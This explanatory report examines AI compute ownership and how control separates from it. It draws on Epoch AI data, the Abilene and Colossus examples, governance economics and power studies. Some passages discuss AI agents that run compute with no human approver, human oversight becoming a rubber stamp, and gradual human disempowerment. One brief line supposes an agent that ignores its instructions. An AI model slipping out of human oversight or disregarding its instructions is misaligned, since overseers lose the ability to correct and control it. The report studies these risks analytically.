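# Who owns computing power and who decides how it is used

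## What owning compute means and what deciding its use means

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from AI chips, processors built for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A handful of companies own most of these chips. The owner of a chip is often not the party that picks its next job, so the fact that people own and run these companies doesn't by itself show that people control what the chips do.

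Oracle, a software and cloud company, owns the chips at Stargate Abilene, an AI data center in Texas, but a different company operates the buildings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that run AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It estimates that all eight buildings at Abilene were running by November 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for the computers and a capacity of about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a common unit for chips of different kinds. Capacity in H100e is the total rated speed of the chips at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the speed of one Nvidia H100, which is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

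The buildings have their own investors and lenders. Crusoe (2025), a data center developer, announced that it was building them through a $15 billion joint venture with funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' notice *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). The bank also led the lenders who supplied another $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The venture leased all of the first two buildings to a single tenant before they were built. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics cites earlier reports that identified the tenant as Oracle.

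To extend the example hypothetically, suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal it was given, works for a research team at OpenAI. Its goal is to find a better recipe for training a small model. The agent writes an experiment and submits a job that needs 512 chips for ten hours, or 5,120 chip-hours. A scheduler, the software that selects which waiting job runs next and on which machines, checks that the team has quota left, holds the job for forty minutes and starts it at midnight. The lenders and Crusoe do not know that the job exists. Oracle's staff may see that some machines are busy. A manager at OpenAI set the team's quota in the spring and has not looked at it since. Who controls those 512 chips until ten in the morning?

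Everyone in the story has some control over the chips, so the word "control" alone is too loose. Operational control is the practical ability to choose and change what a given set of chips is running. For those ten hours, the agent and the scheduler have most of it, within limits that a person set, and the people at OpenAI could take it back if they looked. Oracle's control comes from owning the hardware and from its contract.

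### The companies and the jobs

A cloud company rents out computers that it owns and runs. The largest cloud and internet companies are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists five in the United States (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which together own most of the world's AI compute. All except Meta rent out part of what they own. AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius also rent out compute, but they have fewer chips.

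Large AI companies may own their computing hardware, rent it, or do both. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI model developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Meta owns an enormous amount of hardware but still agreed in March 2026 to buy $12 billion of computing from Nebius. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*, from the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), uses that deal to explain that a site's power, building and machines can each have a different owner.

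A workload is a job or group of jobs that chips run for one purpose. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. In inference, they run the finished model to produce output for customers or for the developer's own staff and agents. Developers also run many experiments to learn how to train the next model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and the smaller part to final training runs. So the typical decision about research compute is probably one of a very large number of modest requests, like the agent's request for 512 chips.

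### From financing a building to stopping a job

Somebody has to finance and build a computing site, keep its capacity or rent it out, and divide that capacity among teams. Somebody also has to propose each workload, approve it, schedule it, monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. The owner has a large role in the first of these steps, but that role shrinks quickly in the later ones.

When a data center is built, the owner chooses the site, size and chips, but lenders can refuse to fund it and a tenant can refuse to lease it. OpenAI did not own the chips at Abilene, but it influenced how many there would be by pulling out of a planned expansion. Epoch AI cites the withdrawal as evidence that plans can change even after construction begins.

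The owner alone decides whether to keep computing capacity or rent it out. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rented its whole Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX did so because it could not make the site work for Grok, after delays in connecting it to other SpaceX data centers and mismatches between chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies, while Elon Musk sidelined internal projects such as the Grok Imagine image generator. Once an owner signs such a lease, however, the tenant makes most of the later decisions.

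Whoever holds the capacity at that point decides how to divide it, a step usually called allocation. At Google and Meta, the parent company splits its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. Outsiders see little of this split, so Epoch AI gives wide ranges for how much the two laboratories use. At Abilene, OpenAI's management makes this decision, and Oracle has no evident part in it.

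The initiator of a workload is the person, organisation or AI agent that proposes or starts it. The approver is whoever authorised that particular workload and could have refused it. An executive who orders a training run on the company's own chips fills both roles and also acts for the owner. In the Abilene illustration, the initiator is an AI agent and there is no approver. The manager granted a standing budget, which is capacity within which jobs start without separate approval, and never saw the experiment.

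Software does the scheduling almost everywhere, and whose software it is depends on the type of rental. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists from universities and Microsoft, describes two common arrangements. In a managed service, the customer submits a training job and has little insight into what the machines then do. In a plainer rental, the customer gets the machines and has to handle job placement and recovery from failures itself. In either case, people write the quotas and priorities, and the scheduler applies them thousands of times without further approval. When chips are scarce, a job that these rules always place behind others is in effect refused.

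Canini and colleagues want to automate more of this. Their proposed system, HarmonAIze, would let the provider's software choose when to save a model's progress or how much data to process at once, within ranges that the tenant sets. The tenant would keep the slower, strategic choices, such as how many machines to use. They propose this because choices inside a single training step come too fast for negotiation.

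The provider and the tenant can each monitor only part of what happens on a cluster. The provider knows the network layout, where jobs are placed and how loaded the cluster is, and often withholds these facts for commercial reasons. The tenant knows what the job is for and how it is going. Canini and colleagues criticize the waste this causes, but it also weakens the owner's control, because an owner who knows only that the machines are busy has little basis for objecting to how they are used.

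A tenant's engineer can cancel a single job, a scheduler can interrupt it for a more urgent one, and an agent with the right permissions can end its own. The owner of the machines can cut off the customer or the power, subject to the contract, but cannot use that power to choose the next experiment. Cutting off access could be decisive in an emergency, though it halts every other job on the same machines and depends on somebody noticing in time.

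### Why count the chips that humans own

There is a reasonable argument for treating human-owned compute as an indicator of human influence, even if ownership loses importance so early in the chain. AI systems cannot run without chips, and an owner may refuse to supply them. If AI systems, or companies that no human directs, began to acquire their own chips, people would lose that power to refuse, and a fall in the share of compute that humans own would be a warning sign. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves".

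Their main worry, though, makes the count look much weaker. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and striking, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what people need. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the dependence ends and deliberate steering loses much of its force. This can happen without any AI system seizing anything, because companies hand over decisions on investment and resource allocation to AI systems that decide faster and better. A company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind its competitors.

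People can keep their property and offices while losing influence over decisions. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may still draw income from the capital they own while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In the political version, elections continue and politicians sign the laws, but they rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In a parallel case at a data center, humans would still own every chip. An executive would sign the yearly compute allocation, but one AI system would have drafted it using another's forecasts, and AI agents would propose the experiments it covers.

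This is an argument from incentives, supported by historical comparisons, and not a measurement of anything that has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues take one comparison from Millidge, whom they cite for the claim that owning capital does not preserve power in times of rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost out to entrepreneurs. The example fits compute imperfectly because the aristocrats owned the old source of wealth, while today's chip owners hold the new one, and because the aristocrats lost to other people. It still shows that owners can lose influence without losing their assets.

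Other objections concern the forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. If disruption would slow or stop that progress, the long-run prediction is doubtful. There would still be a gap between legal ownership and influence, since it opens as soon as an owner delegates decisions.

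An owner might answer that delegating a decision doesn't mean losing control of it, because the owner can take it back, tighten the quota or require a signature. The disagreement is about how hard that would be. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to get harder, because competitors will not wait and because AI work may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. For the economy, they therefore suggest measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises. The agent's 5,120 chip-hours would count as a small amount of that unsupervised spending.

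### Whether humans decide, and how many

Counts of who owns compute do not separate two questions: whether humans or AI systems decide how it is used, and how many humans do. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate often focuses on power concentrating in a small group of people, and ask readers to also consider that much of that power may pass to AI systems.

Imagine a company that owns 100,000 chips. In the first year, its chief executive picks every large workload. In the second, fifty research leads each pick their own. In the third, the same leads keep their posts and budgets, but AI agents propose and start the experiments, and the leads read a monthly summary. A count of who owns the chips would be the same in all three years. Control over their use spreads from one person to fifty in the second year, and most decisions move to software in the third, though the same fifty people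 still have formal authority.

SpaceX in 2026 resembles the first year. Musk weighed renting against developing, put internal projects aside and, according to Udinmwen, warned engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence. Humans are in control here, but very few of them. That may reassure someone who fears that AI systems will take over decisions, but it will not reassure someone who fears a few powerful people. Keeping decisions in human hands can even conflict with spreading them among more people. A rule that required the chief executive to approve every large job would raise the share of workloads that a human approves but reduce the number of humans with a say.

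The questions are also connected. States have needed officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and Kulveit and colleagues count these people's ability to question or refuse orders as a check on rulers. Engineers who propose, approve and launch workloads are in a similar position, on a much smaller scale. If obedient AI agents replace them, an executive needs far fewer people's consent to direct the same chips.

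## Why ownership and control can separate

Companies separated ownership from control long before data centers existed. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors watch over other people's money less carefully than partners watch over their own. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described large American corporations whose shareholders had almost no say in how managers ran them. According to Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Berle and Means were the first to document systematically how common this arrangement was.

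### Shareholders who own without directing

The statistics behind the book appeared a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931). The paper uses "ownership" to mean having an interest in how a business does, "control" to mean having power over it, and "management" to mean acting on its behalf. Under these definitions, a child can own a company that a guardian controls.

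Means defined control of a corporation as the ability, in practice, to choose most of its board of directors. He used that test to classify the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929. Managers with little stock of their own controlled 44% of the companies and 58% of the group's wealth. In another 21% of the companies, somebody kept control through a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or a class of non-voting shares. People who owned half the stock or more controlled only 11% of the companies and 6% of the wealth.

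The Pennsylvania Railroad shows how managers could control a company without owning its shares. Its largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock, and the top twenty together had 2.7%. A small shareholder's vote at the annual meeting counted for almost nothing, so the realistic choice was to abstain or sign a proxy, which gave the vote to a committee. The managers picked that committee, so they could in effect appoint their own successors.

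Owners could still force out a company's managers, but doing so was expensive. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman. He hired lawyers, wrote to thousands of shareholders and won with 59% of all votes. Means thought that someone with the same stake but less money and prestige might have lost.

Means had reasonably definite information on nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspapers and "street knowledge" for many of the others. He also measured who could appoint directors, which isn't the same as who made the decisions. Later historians have questioned how common the separation of ownership and control was. Cheffins and Bank accept in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* that American companies vary, but conclude that the separation is still an appropriate reference point.

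For compute, Oracle's shareholders add another layer above the chain that runs from Oracle to OpenAI to a research team. The Ford Motor Company and the Pennsylvania Railroad are an early example of how counting only ownership misses a large difference in control. Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, and Ford ran it. Shareholders owned all of the Pennsylvania Railroad too, but hardly any of them had a say in how it was run.

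How much the separation matters depends on what the people in control do with their freedom. Ma and Shleifer note that a manager who spends a dollar of company money on a luxury may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so a modest shareholding is enough to discourage such spending. A manager who steals a dollar gains the whole dollar, so the same shareholding does little to discourage theft. Berle and Means worried mainly about theft and self-dealing, and looked to the law for a remedy. Economists in the 1970s worried more about luxuries, and looked to bonuses, lenders and takeovers. The same distinction applies to chips. A team gains little from running a pointless experiment, so a tighter budget may stop it, but a budget is weak protection against someone who diverts the machines to a private purpose.

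### What a contract leaves out

Half a century after Berle and Means, Grossman and Hart (1986) take nearly the opposite position in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They do not distinguish ownership from control, and "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control".

Grossman and Hart start from the fact that nobody can afford to write a contract that covers every situation. A contract gives each side some specific rights and leaves the rest unspecified. They call the remaining rights the residual rights of control, and define the owner of an asset as the party that holds them. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no provision for another print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

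A data center lease leaves similar gaps. Suppose a tenant rents 100,000 chips for five years, and in the third year a new power line makes room for 20,000 more. If the lease doesn't mention expansion, the site's owner can offer the new capacity to the tenant, give it to a competitor or keep it. Ownership therefore matters most when something unplanned happens, as it often does in AI.

Ownership has a more limited effect in Grossman and Hart's formal model, which has two firms and two dates. At the first date, each manager makes an investment that is hard to describe in a contract. At the second, the owner of each firm's assets has the right to decide how to use them. The two sides can bargain before they act, and Grossman and Hart assume that they know the same facts and that bargaining costs nothing. They therefore always agree on the most valuable use, given the investments already made,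 whoever the owner is. Ownership determines how they split the gains, and the split each manager expects affects how much that manager invests at the start.

The model implies that the tenant will get the 20,000 chips if it can put them to the most valuable use, and that the owner will collect a high price. A change of owner would alter the rent and, over time, what gets built, but the chips might still run the same job. In practice, bargaining is slower and the parties know less, so owners probably affect how chips are used more than the model implies.

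Ownership can give less control when rights are hard to enforce. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects that theorists of this school implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights. An asset has many attributes, and other people can capture some of them where measuring and policing them costs money. The owner of a cluster can easily meter its electricity but often can't tell what the tenant's jobs are for, so a residual right to decide their purpose may be worth little.

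### One training run in four steps

Shareholders kept buying stock in companies they did not run, which is odd if managers were free to waste or steal the money. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, tried to explain why such companies survive. Their answer is that well-designed organisations divide each decision among different people, and they distinguish four steps:

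- Initiation is proposing how to use resources.
- Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation is carrying out the approved proposals.
- Monitoring is measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, since the same people usually do both. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. When the people who manage decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, someone else should hold decision control. Accountants follow the same principle when they don't let the clerk who sends bills also record the payments.

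Suppose a research lead at a company that owns its chips wants to train a model on 10,000 of them for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The research lead initiates the decision by writing a proposal. A vice president ratifies it by choosing it over two rival proposals. To implement it, engineers prepare the data and launch the run, and the scheduler assigns the run to machines. Monitoring includes watching for crashes, but in Fama and Jensen's sense it mostly comes later, when someone compares the finished model with what the research lead promised and decides how many chips that team gets next year.

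The shareholders have no part in these decisions. They usually vote on board members, auditors, mergers and new stock. The board can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest plans, perhaps including the purchase of the 10,000 chips. It leaves the rest to employees. Fama and Jensen attribute this delegation to specific knowledge, which is detailed information that is hard to pass from one person to another. The research lead knows why the run should work, but explaining it fully to the board would take weeks.

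An AI agent could propose and carry out such a run while people kept decision control. That arrangement fits Fama and Jensen's account, since companies already work this way with human subordinates. The change is bigger if AI systems also rank the proposals for the vice president and report on how past runs went, because people's decision control is then mostly formal.

Fama and Jensen argue that career concerns help keep decision-makers honest. Colleagues watch one another because they want promotion, and outside directors protect their reputations as experts. An AI agent has no obvious counterpart to a career, so dividing the steps of a decision among several copies of the same model may be a weaker check than dividing them among several people.

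### When approval is a rubber stamp

Fama and Jensen say who should ratify a decision, but a person can ratify a decision without really choosing it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They model how one party can keep all the formal authority while the other acquires most of the real authority.

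In the model, a principal holds formal authority, and a subordinate, whom economists call an agent, looks for projects and proposes one. Below, the principal is an owner who runs workloads on its own chips. At Abilene, the principal would be OpenAI's management. The subordinate may be a person or an AI agent.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | the owner's profit from the project that is best for the owner |
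| b | the agent's private benefit from the project that is best for the agent |
| α | the share of B that the owner can expect if the agent's favourite goes ahead |
| β | the share of b that the agent can expect if the owner's favourite goes ahead |
| E, e | the probabilities that the owner and the agent, respectively, become informed |
| g_P(E), g_A(e) | what it costs the owner and the agent, respectively, to become informed |

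The parties can carry out at most one of at least three projects, which all look alike at the start. Each party puts effort into learning about them and finds out either everything or nothing. Some projects are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The parties can't describe the projects in a contract beforehand, so their contract only sets who decides. In the basic version, the agent earns a fixed wage and doesn't respond to bonuses.

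An informed owner picks the owner's favourite. An uninformed owner with a proposal from an informed agent approves it, because it is worth αB on average, while rejecting it yields nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The expected payoffs are:

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

If the owner is informed with probability 0.1 and the agent with probability 0.9, the owner decides 10% of cases. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, only the agent is informed and the owner accepts the agent's proposal, so the agent has real authority even though the owner formally approves every project. In the remaining 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, neither is informed and nothing goes ahead.

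An approval log would make the owner look even more passive. In a special case of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that the owner and the agent prefer the same one. Both are informed in 9% of cases. If α is 0.8, they disagree in a fifth of those, so the owner overrules the agent in 1.8% of all cases and approves 98% of the agent's proposals. Most of those approvals come from an uninformed owner, but some come from an owner who checked and agreed, and the log doesn't show which are which. If α were only 0.3, with the same E and e, the owner would still approve 93%. Approval rates for AI agents therefore reveal little without evidence of how much the approver knew.

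#### When the owner would look more closely

The owner should keep learning about projects until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − α·e)·B = g_P′(E)

An owner who stays uninformed can expect α·e·B from the agent's proposals, where B is the owner's payoff when informed, e is the agent's competence and α is how closely the agent's aims match the owner's. Becoming informed is worth the difference, B − α·e·B. If e is 0.9, that is 0.28B when α is 0.8 and 0.73B when α is 0.3. A rational owner would therefore become better informed when the stakes grow, the agent's aims drift from the owner's, the agent becomes less competent or checking gets easier.

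The agent's effort satisfies (1 − E)·b = g_A′(e), so an owner who intervenes more gives the agent less reason to search for projects that the owner may overrule. For illustration, this report uses the cost functions g_P(E) = k·B·E²/2 and g_A(e) = b·e²/2, where k is how costly the owner's attention is. The owner's and agent's conditions then give E = (1 − α)/(k − α) and e = 1 − E, and k = 2.8 reproduces the example.

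| Situation | E | e | Owner's choice | Agent's proposal | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: α = 0.8, k = 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Agent's aims drift: α = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| Checking costs half as much: k = 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Same, but the agent's effort stays fixed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 20% | 72% | 8% |

In the third row, cheaper checking reduces the owner's payoff after costs from 0.73B to 0.61B, because the agent stops trying as hard. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss can benefit from being overloaded, since an overloaded boss can't interfere. Promising to stay away and play golf would not work, because the subordinate knows that the boss could come back to the office.

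AI agents may not fit this part of the model. How hard an AI agent searches probably depends more on its instructions and compute budget than on how likely it is to get its way. The last row is then the better guide, and it shows that easier checking raises the owner's payoff slightly, to 0.75B. If so, owners have less reason to leave AI agents alone than to leave human researchers alone.

Owners are also more likely to rubber-stamp projects when one manager supervises many agents or when time is short. If a manager supervises m agents, the burden on the manager depends on the total attention m·E, so each project gets less attention as the number of agents grows. In a version of the model where a product soon becomes obsolete, each day of checking loses a day's profit, and an owner who trusts the agent enough approves without checking. Both conditions are likely wherever large numbers of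 AI agents submit short experiments.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement like the standing budget at Abilene, in which the principal can stop a project after it starts, at a cost c. A rational principal stops the project only when the loss from letting it continue is larger than c.

The model has an exception when a project would harm the owner and the agent can supply evidence that the owner can verify. Even an ignorant owner can then refuse to sign until the agent rules that project out. For example, an executive who doesn't understand an experiment could still demand proof that it stays within a spending cap or has no access to the internet. Formal authority then protects the owner from the worst outcomes, but the agent still chooses among the acceptable projects.

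### Counting proposals and vetoes

Political scientists had tried to measure real authority decades earlier. Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, studied New Haven, Connecticut. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real estate. Dahl wanted to know whether people with such resources actually governed.

To find out who held influence in New Haven, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations rather than inferring it from property records. He recorded whose proposals succeeded and who vetoed the proposals of others. The most influential people differed from one area to the next. Dahl concluded that New Haven had "dispersed inequalities", meaning that wealth, popularity and public office each gave some influence, but no one group was ahead in all of them. A register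 of large AI workloads could apply the same method by recording who proposed each workload and who blocked it.

Counting this way can credit the wrong person. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, gives the example of Sidney Silverman, a British member of parliament who introduced a bill to abolish hanging. The bill was heading for failure until the government rearranged the order of business to let it pass. Silverman initiated the bill, but he could not have succeeded alone. An AI agent whose experiment runs only because a manager cleared the queue is in a similar position. The reassessment also criticizes Dahl for never defining a veto.

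Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a deeper objection in 1962 and developed it in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). People with power can keep a question from ever coming up for decision, and a study of decisions alone misses this use of power. Bachrach and Baratz call it nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures. Suppose everyone at an AI company knows that large allocations of computing power go only to work that will improve the next product. Nobody bothers to propose a 20,000-chip study of the current model's failures, so the log contains neither a proposal nor a veto.

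New Haven itself is a plausible case, because serious grievances existed there while influence looked widely dispersed. *Power in New Haven* cites a critic who found no sign that any decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 was Black. Many of the city's important disputes in the early 1960s were about the treatment of Black residents, including school busing and integrated housing, and severe riots followed later in the decade.

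Defenders of Dahl's method can reply that researchers can't count proposals nobody made. The list of things that did not happen is endless, so a researcher free to choose from it can find whatever hidden power they already suspect. An empty agenda may also mean that people are content. These are good reasons to demand evidence for a particular nondecision, such as a withdrawn draft, a rule that made an application pointless or testimony from the people who gave up, but not to assume that no nondecisions occurred. Aghion and Tirole ran into the same problem when they suggested counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, and they warn that the count needs correcting for subordinates who censor themselves.

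### The power to switch chips off

Nondecisions are also a reason to count owners. If tenants never ask for what an owner would refuse, the owner has influence that won't appear in any list of proposals and vetoes.

Chips suit this kind of influence because they are excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them. Someone who has copied a dataset or a model can keep using it after the owner objects, but a tenant can't copy a chip. Chips are also rival, since two jobs can't use the same capacity at once. When the owner withholds a chip or switches it off, even an AI agent that ignores its instructions has to stop using it. To stop a workload, a government would also need to know whose machines to order switched off. A group that shares its data and models still depends on whoever has the chips. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) places frontier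 compute among the most rival AI resources and, citing Sastry and colleagues (2024), counts the compute bottleneck as an obstacle to governing AI collectively.

Bachrach and Baratz give a way to test whether the power to withhold chips counts as influence if the owner never uses it. They treat power as a relation between two parties, not a possession. One party has power over another when the two want different things and the other gives way for fear of losing something it values more. For an available sanction to give its holder this power, the threatened party must know what the holder wants, regard the sanction as a real loss, care about that loss more than about what it would give up by complying, and believe that the threat is serious.

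A cloud owner that can cut off a tenant has real power over it, but only over a narrow range of decisions. If the lease forbids cyberattacks and the tenant drops a project because it might lose its machines, the owner has exercised power without cutting off access. If the tenant never wanted to run attacks, the clause has changed nothing. The owner has typically expressed no wish about which of two ordinary training experiments the tenant should run, so the tenant has nothing to comply with.

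Owners also have less control when their threats to intervene aren't credible. Bachrach and Baratz quote a journalist's account of France in the early 1960s, when Charles de Gaulle pursued a European policy that excluded the United States while relying on American nuclear protection. Washington could have withdrawn the protection, but doing so would have been a disaster for Washington too. A chip owner that depends on one tenant's rent has a similar problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the cost c of stepping in is so high that only an extreme loss would justify it, and a tenant who knows this can ignore the owner's milder preferences.

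Obedience can be misleading evidence of power. If a president sends Congress only bills it already likes, all of them will pass, but Bachrach and Baratz argue that this doesn't show power over Congress. Similarly, an owner who writes only lease terms that tenants would accept anyway may get perfect compliance while having little influence.

Even an unused power can shape large decisions if the other side depends on what its holder could withhold. *Power in New Haven* quotes an account of the city's redevelopment in the mid-1960s, which looked like a failure until Mayor Richard Lee persuaded the department store Macy's to open a branch. One of Lee's administrators later admitted that losing Macy's would have been "just awful". A researcher who counted successful proposals would credit the mayor and might overlook the store. To find the store's influence, the researcher would have to ask what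 Lee would have planned if Macy's had been unable to refuse. For compute, the researcher would ask which workloads a tenant would run, or an AI agent would propose, if the owner could no longer take the chips away.

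## What counts of chip owners and chip users show

Knowing who could take chips away from a tenant or an AI agent requires a list of chip owners. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they have bought, so Epoch AI infers ownership, mostly from sales. It also estimates how much compute the largest AI developers use. Both datasets use H100-equivalents, so they can be compared.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

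Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and reported average prices. It then divides those chips among buyers.

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips but doesn't publish what each customer bought, so it is hard to work out who owns them. The company has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers. For example, Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers brought in about 88% of the total, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was a little over 21%.

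Epoch AI then compares these shares with the buyers' reported capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during a year of rapid AI construction. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

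Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is larger than their share of chip revenue. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and receive a discount d, each dollar buys them (1 − h·d)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market and a 10% discount, they get 0.95/0.90 times as many, or about 6% more.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, each time drawing a plausible value for every input, and reports the median result and a 90% range.

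Other owners are easier to count. Google designs its own TPUs, and as far as Epoch AI could tell, it had sold none to outsiders by the end of 2025, so all of them count as Google's. Amazon's Trainium chips likewise count as Amazon's. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised AI clouds, disclosed its number of GPUs when it prepared to go public and later reported its power capacity each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had roughly 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

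Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors, so even its own figures for final customers are partly estimates. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies, so they probably don't affect the figures for the largest owners.

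### Five companies with 71% of the world's AI compute

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners.

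Epoch AI had earlier published lower numbers in the newsletter that announced the data, giving the five companies about two-thirds of the total, up from about 60%. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Epoch AI corrected the error in April 2026 and reported that it had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. The error is large enough to explain the difference. If the five companies own 14.2 million H100e, their share is 71% of a 20 million total but 68% of a 21 million total.

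Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of the 71% figure because its data for that quarter weren't final. Most of today's chips were probably sold after the period the figure covers. The world total roughly tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so buyers added around 13 million that year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million H100e, more than all earlier years combined.

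The five companies' share may have slipped since then. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates to be roughly 600,000 chips. Each chip is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so Anthropic would own nearly 1.4 million H100e. If Anthropic had instead rented these chips from Google, as it has rented TPUs before, Google would own them. The hyperscalers' share can therefore fall without any change in who uses the chips or what they run.

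The reverse also happens. When Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May 2026, about 280,000 H100e changed users and none changed owners.

#### What "owning" means in the count

Epoch AI says its owner data is meant to show which companies "control the world's AI compute", but it assigns ownership informally, without legal or financial criteria. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, not to the AI developer that uses them. If a technology company shares a data center with outside investors, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2, Epoch AI usually credits the technology company with all of it. It also ignores debt secured by the chips.

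These choices are sensible for measuring how much compute exists and roughly where it sits in the industry, but they leave out others who may influence how it is used, such as a lender that could claim the machines after a default. They also don't show when a company rents chips and then rents them out again, as Microsoft does with some chips from smaller clouds. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The chips behind that revenue count as CoreWeave's, although Microsoft may decide which customers get them and those customers decide what to run.

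The H100e unit also leaves out memory and software, so a chip may do better or worse on real work than you'd expect from its rated speed. This could affect Google's lead the most, because almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e come from its own TPUs.

### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a second dataset, which covers five frontier developers, the companies and divisions that build the most capable models. It counts the capacity available to each developer for research, training and inference, including chips that happen to be idle. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

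| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
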